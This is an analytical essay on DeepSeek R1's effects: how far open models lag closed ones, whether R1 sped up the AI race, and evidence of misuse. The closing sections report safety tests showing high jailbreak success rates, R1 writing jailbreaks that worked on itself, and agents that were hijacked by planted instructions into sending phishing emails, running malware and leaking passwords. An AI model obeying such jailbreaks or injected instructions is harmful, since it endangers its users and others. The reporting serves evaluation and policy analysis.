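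| o3 (147.3), on sale 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), 27 January 2026 | 286 days |
| o3 (147.3), announced 20 December 2024 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), 27 January 2026 | 403 days |

R1 scored well above o1-preview on this index, so the 130 days between their releases overstate the lag. The 46 days between o1 and R1 understate it, because R1 scored three points below o1. The first open model to outscore o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released more than seven months after o1. But the margins of error for R1 and o1 overlap, and the two models scored about the same on the mathematics and programming tests in DeepSeek's paper.

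The same difficulty arises with o3, which OpenAI announced a month before R1 came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first open model in Epoch AI's table to outscore it, 13 months after the announcement. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had come within a point and a half of o3 the summer before. Anyone who calls that a tie gets 217 days from the announcement, or only 100 from the day OpenAI began to sell o3. (The version that Epoch AI scored is the one on sale in April, which may differ from what OpenAI showed in December.)

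The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, as Ihle and colleagues (2026) explain in *How far behind are open models?* One method starts with an open model and measures the age of the closed model it equals. For R1, that was between six weeks and four months. The other starts with the best closed model and measures how long an open model takes to equal it. For o3, the best closed model in January 2025, that took between seven and thirteen months from its announcement.

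Headlines about R1 relied on the backward-looking number, the time R1 took to match an earlier closed model, because it was the only one available. People preparing for an ability to become available for anyone to download need the forward-looking number, the time until an open model has that ability, which nobody can measure until it happens.

### The lag after R1

Epoch AI's table also allows the lag to be compared over time by a single rule. The lag is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model to the release of the open model.

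| Open model | Released | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 105 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 46 days |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

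R1 has the shortest lag in the table. Using another method, Ihle and colleagues also found that the lag was smallest around R1, and that it grew afterwards. They set score thresholds on 17 tests, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. They made about 110 such measurements.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a larger gap using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which estimates test difficulty and model ability together so that old and new models share a scale. By the same rule as in the table, R1 was 130 days behind, nearly three times the figure from Epoch AI's scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind six months earlier, so on this evidence R1 wasn't the closest an open model had come.

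On a third index, the lag appears to have fallen sharply. By yaroslavvb's count, it went from 9.8 months for V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then was 3.4 months in June for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Prediction*, a post by Doubleword, a company that works with open models, extrapolated a similar trend and forecast that the gap would close around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

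In Doubleword's own data, the average lag across 18 sets of test results stayed almost flat at just under five months. In programming, open models went from 15 months behind to a month or two, but they slipped back a little on most other tests. Whether an index shows open models catching up therefore depends partly on how much weight it gives programming. SemiAnalysis adds that tests reflect the period that produced them, so any fixed set is misleading when applied to several years of models.

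In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months. In late 2024, it had estimated a lag of about a year, but over much of the same period as the three-month estimate, so the difference between those two figures partly reflects a change of method.

### Why government testers found a longer lag

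Estimates differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, evaluated the model in the month of its release and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026), nearly four times yaroslavvb's figure. CAISI still considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*.

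Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Ihle and colleagues found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests that keep their questions private. A developer can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until its scores on them rise. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open ones do it more. In CAISI's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that outsiders can't download, V4 Pro solved 46%, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

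Private tests have faults of their own, and several of them exaggerate the lag. The people who run such tests often send open models to outside hosting companies, to keep DeepSeek or Alibaba from seeing the questions, and these hosts sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has seen most of its problems. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky score. The truth for general ability in spring 2026 was probably somewhere around six months, which is also what Epoch AI gets if it requires an open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed one's. (It gets four months by accepting a closed model as matched unless it is significantly better.)

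### Kimi K3 and its successor

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the reaction was much like the one to R1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the announcement with American leaders' comfortable estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reports that analysts told the South China Morning Post the gap could shrink to weeks.

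Measurements still put Kimi K3 behind closed models. Raschka later put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. He pointed out that Moonshot had reported all its scores with the model at maximum effort, which usually takes far more tokens than the closed models use in similar tests. The British and American testing institutes jointly found it "significantly below" the newest closed models at attacking computer systems. In August the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that closed models had been about six months ahead for several years and would probably stay there.

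Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. Moonshot announced it in October and released the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on the Progress Index. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistook the 93 days for the time Moonshot had needed to catch up, which was 64 days. The lag grows every day between open releases and drops when the next one arrives, so a figure from release day always understates the usual lag. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

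Open models have gained some ground in cyberattack skills, where the lag matters most to people worried about misuse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months as of July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It reports that the lag has broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reached a similar figure in October for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

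On these estimates, open models have mostly lagged closed ones by two to eight months, and the gap was unusually small when R1 came out. The estimates don't show that R1 began a steady decline towards zero. An Artificial Analysis talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, gave a similar range of roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

Chinese companies did catch up with the best open models from other countries, but they did so about six months before R1. Most people found out only when R1 was released. When Ihle and colleagues counted only Chinese open models, the lag behind closed models was much longer than for open models as a whole until July 2024, and almost the same after that. In December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one.

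A steady lag in months can still hide a growing difference in ability if AI is improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, each model can complete half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so their lead amounts to

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

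which means that they handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that it was fewer months behind than earlier models had been, but that "the months are denser now".

### Did the moment pass?

Amodei's other checkable claim was about R1's timing. He said R1 arrived at a "crossover point" in early 2025, when several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply, and he expected that period to end rapidly.

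Nearly two years after R1, more companies could make good reasoning models than when Amodei said that this moment would soon pass. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open models. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot and Xiaomi 54 points each on its Intelligence Index and DeepSeek 52, while the best closed model, GPT-5.5, had 60. Mozilla reported in September that the top four models on that index were closed and the next four were open. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

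Amodei's prediction holds up better if he meant models as good as the very best, because the leaders stayed ahead and, by Epoch AI's scores, no open model has come as close as R1 did. But he wrote "good reasoning models", and he expected fewer companies to make them because of the money required. Companies behind the leaders needed much less money than he supposed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold drop per year, costs should have fallen by only about half in that time.

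Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and some of Kimi's score may come from tuning to public tests. Moonshot may also have saved a lot by training on American models' outputs, as Anthropic accused it of doing in February 2026. Amodei's essay explicitly set distillation aside. If distillation kept the followers close, that omission is the most likely reason his forecast failed.

### Models that outsiders never see

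All these estimates rest on the dates when companies released their models, and companies often have a model for some time before they release it. If the closed developer holds its model back for a time *h*(closed) and the open developer for *h*(open), then

$$\text{measured lag} = \text{true lag} + h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{closed}}$$

DeepSeek also held models back, since it had an R1-series model early enough to help train V3. But closed companies probably wait longer on the whole, because they have safety, commercial and competitive reasons not to release their best models, as Epoch AI notes. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before selling it. When closed companies wait longer, the lag measured from release dates is too short. For example, if Anthropic had held back Claude Fable 5.1 three months longer than Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro (an invented figure), the 64 days between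 their releases would mean a true lag of about five months.

An estimate of how far ahead American companies are should include the hidden months, but an estimate of how much warning the world gets should usually leave them out. Alexander counts on closed models to give about six months' notice of what open ones will be able to do, and that notice starts only when people outside the company learn what its model can do. Keeping a model secret lengthens the company's lead but gives hospitals, software firms and governments no extra time to prepare.

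## Did R1 speed up the leading labs and the race with China?

The world also has less time to prepare if the leading companies move faster. Bengio thought R1 had sped up the race. Mowshowitz was more afraid of the American reaction. He expected companies and the government to decide that they had to beat China and to drop any safety measure that slowed them down. A week after the release, Sam Altman of OpenAI praised R1, called the new competitor invigorating, and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions.

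But the labs were already moving quickly, and OpenAI had announced its next model, o3, a month before R1's release on 20 January 2025. To tell whether R1 made a difference, one has to compare what companies and governments had planned before the release with what they did afterwards.

### What happened after 20 January

In the table, "probably caused" means the event would have been unlikely that year without R1. "Probably hastened" means the event was coming anyway but might have come later or on a smaller scale without R1. "Merely later" means the event came after R1 but there is no good reason to connect the two.

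| Date in 2025 | Event | Effect of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate, a plan for data centres | Merely later |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to people who use ChatGPT for free | Probably hastened |
| 23 January | President Trump orders an AI action plan | Merely later |
| 24 January | Meta plans capital spending of $60–65 billion for the year | Merely later |
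| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17% | Probably caused |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Merely later, or hastened by days |
| Early February | OpenAI shows more of o3-mini's chain of thought | Probably caused |
| 17 February | Xi Jinping receives DeepSeek's founder and other business leaders | Probably caused |
| 31 March | OpenAI says it will release an open-weight model | Probably hastened |
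| 5 April | Meta releases Llama 4 | Perhaps delayed |
| 16 April | OpenAI starts selling the full o3 | Merely later |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Merely later, apart from some of its support for open models |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases the open-weight gpt-oss models | Probably hastened |

Stargate is the clearest case of an investment that wasn't a response to R1. It was announced on 21 January, one day after R1's release, when few people outside the field had heard of the model. Three companies would need longer than that to agree on a four-year, $500 billion plan.

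R1 mainly changed how companies priced, displayed and shared their models. There is little evidence that it sped up the release of the strongest models.

### OpenAI's next releases

In December 2024, Altman said that o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o3, would come out around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he said that OpenAI had finished o3-mini and would release it in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* o3-mini came out exactly two weeks later.

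Wired nevertheless reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since "about two weeks" is imprecise, but OpenAI probably moved the release up by a week or so at most. It also didn't need to skip safety tests to do so. Altman had already thanked the outside testers on 17 January, and OpenAI (2025) says it assessed the model's risks the same way it assessed o1's.

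R1 probably had more effect on the terms of o3-mini's release. People could use R1 for free in DeepSeek's app, and o3-mini was the first reasoning model that OpenAI offered to free users. Altman announced the free access on 23 January, and on 26 January he promised ChatGPT Plus subscribers 100 o3-mini messages a day. By the time they got the model on 31 January, DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart and OpenAI had raised the allowance to 150.

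OpenAI charged about $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, roughly twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, programming and science. Because o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, OpenAI's price for reasoning at that level fell by more than 90%. It's hard to say how much of this drop was due to R1, because OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as the cheap version in December, without naming a price.

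The full o3 is better evidence on whether R1 sped up the strongest models, because it is the model OpenAI would have rushed if R1 had put the company in a great hurry. OpenAI released it eleven weeks after o3-mini, which is a long gap to call "shortly afterwards".

OpenAI did change its mind about hiding the chain of thought. Within three weeks of R1's release, it was showing users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, also connected the change with R1. Many users liked reading R1's reasoning, and hiding o3-mini's reasoning gave OpenAI less protection once anyone could collect R1's.

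R1 could have sped up the leading labs by showing them DeepSeek's methods, undercutting their prices, or making Americans afraid of losing to China.

### What the leading labs learned from DeepSeek

A week after the release, William Falcon of Lightning AI told Fortune that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would quickly adopt DeepSeek's improvements, and that he would be shocked if they hadn't already started. These companies had far more chips than DeepSeek, so they could have achieved more with the same methods. There is little public evidence that they did this, and most of it is about Meta.

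On 29 January Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that DeepSeek had made advances "that we will hope to implement in our systems", Fortune (2025) reported. Meta's next models, Llama 4, were its first to use a mixture of experts, the design that V3 and R1 use. The Decoder attributed the change to DeepSeek's influence. Meta had deliberately avoided the design for Llama 3 because it wanted stable training, according to Wolfe's *Llama 4*.

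But Zuckerberg also said on 29 January that Meta had just finished training a small version of Llama 4 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so Meta can't have designed that version in response to R1. The idea didn't originate with DeepSeek either, since Wolfe counts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, among the successful mixture-of-experts models. Llama 4 also uses a few large experts, whereas DeepSeek uses hundreds of small ones (jianyuh, 2025, *LLM Architecture Evolution*), so Meta didn't copy the design wholesale, though it may have taken encouragement from DeepSeek.

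Trying to learn from DeepSeek may even have slowed Meta down. Siegler quotes a news report saying that R1 surprised the company and made it rethink how it built Llama, and that Llama 4's troubles began with that rethink. Llama 4 came out late, and that summer Meta was offering individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to help restart its AI work.

OpenAI had less to learn, since it already had the central idea. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. A former OpenAI researcher thought DeepSeek had done similar reinforcement learning "but they did it with better data and cleaner stack", according to another Wired story, relayed by Futurism. If so, OpenAI could have learned from DeepSeek's engineering. But researchers at leading American companies told Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, that R1's efficiency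 was within the range they expected from normal progress.

The gpt-oss models are the only OpenAI models from that period whose structure outsiders can examine. They too have fewer and larger experts than DeepSeek's models. Raschka, who catalogues the designs of open models, also classes them separately from DeepSeek's because they handle attention differently. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. These comparisons cover only structure, and outsiders could not tell from the finished weights whether OpenAI had borrowed a training method from DeepSeek.

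The clearest case of copying is by Mistral, a French lab. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, it adopted V3's architecture for its Mistral 3 Large model. But Mistral was not among the leaders, and it copied the base model's design, which DeepSeek had published before R1.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January because investors thought AI companies would need fewer of its chips, CNBC Africa reported. The company lost about $600 billion in market value. American and European technology shares lost nearly $1 trillion in total.

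DeepSeek undoubtedly triggered the sell-off, but the timing is odd. DeepSeek had published V3, along with the $5.6 million figure for training it, a month earlier, and R1 had been available for a week. Investors reacted to neither release and sold only when DeepSeek's app became popular and newspapers began to write about it. Mowshowitz, who bought more Nvidia shares that day, thought investors had misread the news, because companies that could do more with each chip would want more chips. When Lovely wrote in February, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month.

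DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024, and Lovely expected it to do the same in America. The open weights let American companies race to host R1 on their own machines, and prices fell sharply, according to Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*. DeepSeek could not have served all those customers itself, since demand overloaded its service within days and it had to suspend new registrations.

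### Fear of losing to China

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik was the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 and led their government to spend heavily on space and science. The next day Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Samuel Hammond, a policy economist who wanted stricter enforcement of the chip controls, rejected the comparison. He argued that a well-informed observer would have expected models about this good.

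The companies used the same language. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told CNBC on 30 January that OpenAI's mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race". OpenAI's stated mission had been to make sure that human-level AI benefits everyone. Weil's remark is good evidence that the tone changed, but OpenAI could have changed its tone without changing its plans.

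R1 probably did not prompt the government's main AI policy of 2025, although the title, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, makes it look like a response. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, and gave his advisers 180 days, which is almost exactly how long they took. He had just revoked his predecessor's AI order and would have needed a replacement in any case.

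DeepSeek more plausibly influenced the part of the plan on open-weight models, which encourages American companies to release them, partly because they could become standards around the world. Zuckerberg had made this argument on 29 January, when he said that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important for it to be American (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). But NTIA had already recommended against restrictions in 2024, so R1 at most strengthened a policy that the government was leaning towards.

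Some politicians drew the opposite conclusion. The *Interconnects* essay mentions a bill that would have required model weights to stay in the United States, with prison terms for violators. Congress did not pass it in 2025. The same fear could have led to closing American models or to publishing more of them, and the second approach prevailed that year.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 came out. The *Interconnects* essay treats the meeting as a consequence of the release, but the invitation must have come earlier, perhaps because of V3. R1 better explains the more prominent meeting with Xi in February, and why many Chinese local governments and hospitals began to use DeepSeek's models that winter.

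Official favour doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek faster. Mowshowitz expected it to release V4 and R2 in 2025, but V4 came out in April 2026, fifteen months after R1.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 31 January Altman said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Two months later he announced OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In August the company released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

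Altman later told CNBC that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. According to NDTV, he said this "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only reason. He named DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples of these models. Kimi K2 came out in July, so it can't have influenced the announcement in March. *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (Gordon, 2025) also describes the release as an answer to the Chinese models that followed R1.

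*Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports other reasons that people in the industry gave for OpenAI's decision to release an open model. Banks want to keep customers' data on their own machines, and manufacturers want models that run inside equipment with no internet connection. OpenAI had nothing to sell them. It was also competing with Meta for developers' loyalty. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks did not think the decision was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek.

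These reasons existed before January 2025, and OpenAI had not acted on them. OpenAI had even argued that it couldn't release open models because Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. R1 weakened that argument, because Chinese companies now had a good reasoning model. Most likely, OpenAI would have released an open model eventually and R1 made it do so sooner.

This did affect the spread of AI, but it hardly affected the frontier. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI kept its most valuable know-how private. OpenAI also released its stronger, closed GPT-5 in the same week.

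### If R1 had been closed

Suppose DeepSeek had built the same model and offered it in the same free app and at the same price, but had not released the weights.

| Way in which R1 could speed up the race | What it depended on | Effect of an equally good closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn DeepSeek's methods | The published papers | The same if DeepSeek still published them, otherwise very little |
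| Rivals have to cut prices | A low price and enough chips to serve customers | Weaker, because only DeepSeek's chips could serve it |
| Americans fear that China is catching up | A Chinese company near the frontier | About the same |
| Americans fear that the world will build on Chinese models | Weights that anyone can use | Much weaker |

The timing of the market's fall supports the third row. The open weights had been available for a week before investors panicked, and the app that got their attention would have worked just as well with closed weights.

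Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a closed model, on the same day as R1. It reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME, about two points below R1's, but hardly anyone in the West noticed. This doesn't establish that open weights caused the reaction to R1, because few Americans had heard of Moonshot, and Kimi k1.5 had neither a famously low training cost nor a hit app in America. DeepSeek's V3 was open, Chinese and cheap to train, and it caused no panic either. Unlike both models, R1 had a large number of ordinary American users.

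R1's openness mattered most later, by letting American companies sell R1 for less than OpenAI charged for o1 and by giving OpenAI and the White House a reason to promote open American models. People who worry about an arms race therefore have more reason to blame January's alarm on the existence of a strong Chinese model than on its open weights.

### Did cheap models make racing less attractive?

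R1 could also have slowed the race. A company that spends heavily to be first earns its money back while customers have no cheap alternative. If it makes a profit of *m* a month during that time, the time lasts *T* months, and the model costs *C* to develop, then its gain is

$$\text{gain} = m \times T - C$$

A hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month would gain its company $800 million if a cheap equivalent appeared after twelve months, but lose it $100 million if one appeared after six. DeepSeek reduced both monthly earnings (*m*) and the time before a cheap equivalent appears (*T*) by publishing a near-equal of o1 within months and charging a twenty-seventh of the price.

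Lovely argued that R1 was bad news for companies like OpenAI that sell little besides AI. If American labs had already achieved similar efficiency, as Amodei implied, then R1 would force down their prices without lowering their costs. Cheap models would suit Microsoft or Meta better, since those companies can put AI into products that already make money. Some investors told Fortune (2025) that they might have to reconsider investment in closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

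But a short *T* can also make a company hurry, because it has to release something better to keep charging high prices. DeepSeek's methods might lower *C* as well. The formula counts only the profits from one model, while many people at these companies and some of their investors believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain far more.

R1 did not deter OpenAI's investors. In the week that Nvidia's shares fell, SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI. By the end of March, OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly twice its value the previous October. It was the largest round ever raised by a private technology company. Lovely believed such valuations were incompatible with a future in which AI is a cheap commodity. That may turn out to be right about the investors' returns, but OpenAI still had the money to spend on the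 race.

Demand for chips stayed strong too. SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 had "exploded" after V3 came out in December, and that the increase did not slow after R1. Chen said that OpenAI could now improve its models both by making the base models larger and by training them more in reasoning, and that it planned to put computing power into both.

Meta's capital spending was $39 billion in 2024. On the Friday before the market fell, it announced a plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg kept to that plan the following Wednesday, saying it was too early to judge whether DeepSeek's methods changed how much a company should build. A year later Meta forecast spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, according to Goldman (2026), and it has since raised the top of that range to $145 billion.

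These figures are strong evidence against the idea that R1 made companies spend less. They don't show that it made them spend more, because the increase for 2025 was already planned and much else happened before the next increase. When Zuckerberg promised a "major AI acceleration" for 2026, Meta was trying to catch up with three American companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

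## Did the release lead to serious misuse?

Twenty-two months after DeepSeek released R1, nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe, or anything close to one, to a downloaded copy of it. People who favour open weights can fairly cite this against those who warned about releasing them. How much this counts depends on what the warnings were and on whether R1 could have done anything very dangerous.

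### What the warnings said

Hardly anyone who favored restrictions predicted that R1 itself would cause a disaster. Mowshowitz called the weakness of models at the time, including R1, the "only known defense" against the worst uses. He also expected people to use open models for everyday abuses such as scams and spam. Bengio said terrorists might use models like DeepSeek's, which is hard to refute because it is only a claim about what might happen.

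Some of these predictions are much easier to check than others. Someone has almost certainly used R1 to write a scam email, but almost nobody would know. If R1 had helped someone kill thousands of people, it would probably be public knowledge, but few people predicted that. Advocates of restriction mainly predicted that serious harm would follow once open models passed some level of ability. R1's release is a test of that prediction only if R1 had passed that level.

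### Anthropic's bioweapons test

Dario Amodei gave the most alarming account of DeepSeek's models in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, shortly after R1's release. He said that Anthropic tests, for national security reasons, whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

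Amodei was talking about how freely the model answered, which doesn't show that R1 was the most dangerous model Anthropic had tested. He went on to say, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He spoke of "the DeepSeek model" without naming R1, though R1 had prompted the interview, and he gave no scores.

He said open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale, and he didn't argue that DeepSeek should have kept R1 closed. He thought a model's power mattered most for security. He didn't want China to get a very powerful American model by theft or download, and he wasn't concerned about it getting a weak one either way.

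### How freely R1 answered

DeepSeek's own safety tests measured much the same thing. The 1,120 questions that its researchers put to R1 covered 28 subjects, from discrimination to cybercrime, in Chinese and English, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. They then combined the questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these shares of unsafe answers:

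| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter on DeepSeek's service searches each conversation for risky keywords and has V3 review any that contain them. With the filter, R1 did about as well as o1 on plain questions and better on jailbreaks, mainly because the service refused 87% of the jailbreaks. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to about six in seven jailbreaks. The closed models were tested with any filters their companies use, which probably explains part of the gap between o1 and unfiltered R1.

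Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers to questions about illegal behaviour were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter.

Since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals, these percentages matter more for casual misuse than for determined attackers.

An answer can be rated unsafe without being dangerous. Without its filter, R1 scored 35% for safety on a public test called HarmBench, which DeepSeek attributes to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. But DeepSeek acknowledges that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning makes such plans more workable.

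An academic study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), likewise found that R1 answered many harmful requests. It reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, which fits DeepSeek's own figures. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on two small open models, one from Google and one from Meta.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published results for R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. An announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, calls R1-0528 the most secure of DeepSeek's models, but a common jailbreak got it to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement isn't neutral, since it quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but the 94% is not far from the 85.9% that DeepSeek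 reported for R1.

CAISI also tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks for a user. On average, agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Such attacks harm the people using the agent, so weak safeguards endanger honest users too.

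These tests measured how readily R1 answered, but none measured whether its answers would have enabled anyone to do serious harm. DeepSeek was behind in CAISI's tests of ability. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model in the evaluation.

### The record of misuse

Many people have had the chance to misuse DeepSeek's models. Downloads rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, according to NIST. But when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company sees what they ask it. Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies that host models and concerns their own products.

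Serious misuse of closed models is well documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it could detect because the people behind them were using Claude. The operations include Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, data theft for extortion, and a network of dating apps whose 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

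Some of these cases also involved other developers' models. Anthropic doesn't name those models, so none of the cases below can be linked to R1.

| Case | What the other model did | Was it a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Runs inside the finished platform | Yes |
| Online service for virus researchers | Answered questions that Claude refused | Unclear |
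| Dating-app network | Suggested replies for human staff to send | Unclear, but it was too small to be the full R1 |

In Mali, someone who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to design and program a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept running because it uses a language model on its owner's machines. This is a clear example of what supporters of restrictions fear from open weights, which nobody can recall after release, although Claude, the model used to build the platform, is closed.

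The service for virus researchers had dozens of users, some linked to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic investigated it in May 2026 after blocking a request about research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Its developers had set up a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused, and they returned within days after Anthropic banned them. Anthropic doesn't consider its biology cases evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat, but this case shows that a company's refusals achieve little while a more permissive model, open or closed, is available elsewhere.

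Closed models also had gaps in their safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models without its weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, many of them poorly. Judged by marginal risk, R1 looks less dangerous as a result, because a would-be attacker had other ways to reach a better, unfiltered model. However, Anthropic could close the gap once it knew of it, while DeepSeek can't add a filter to copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

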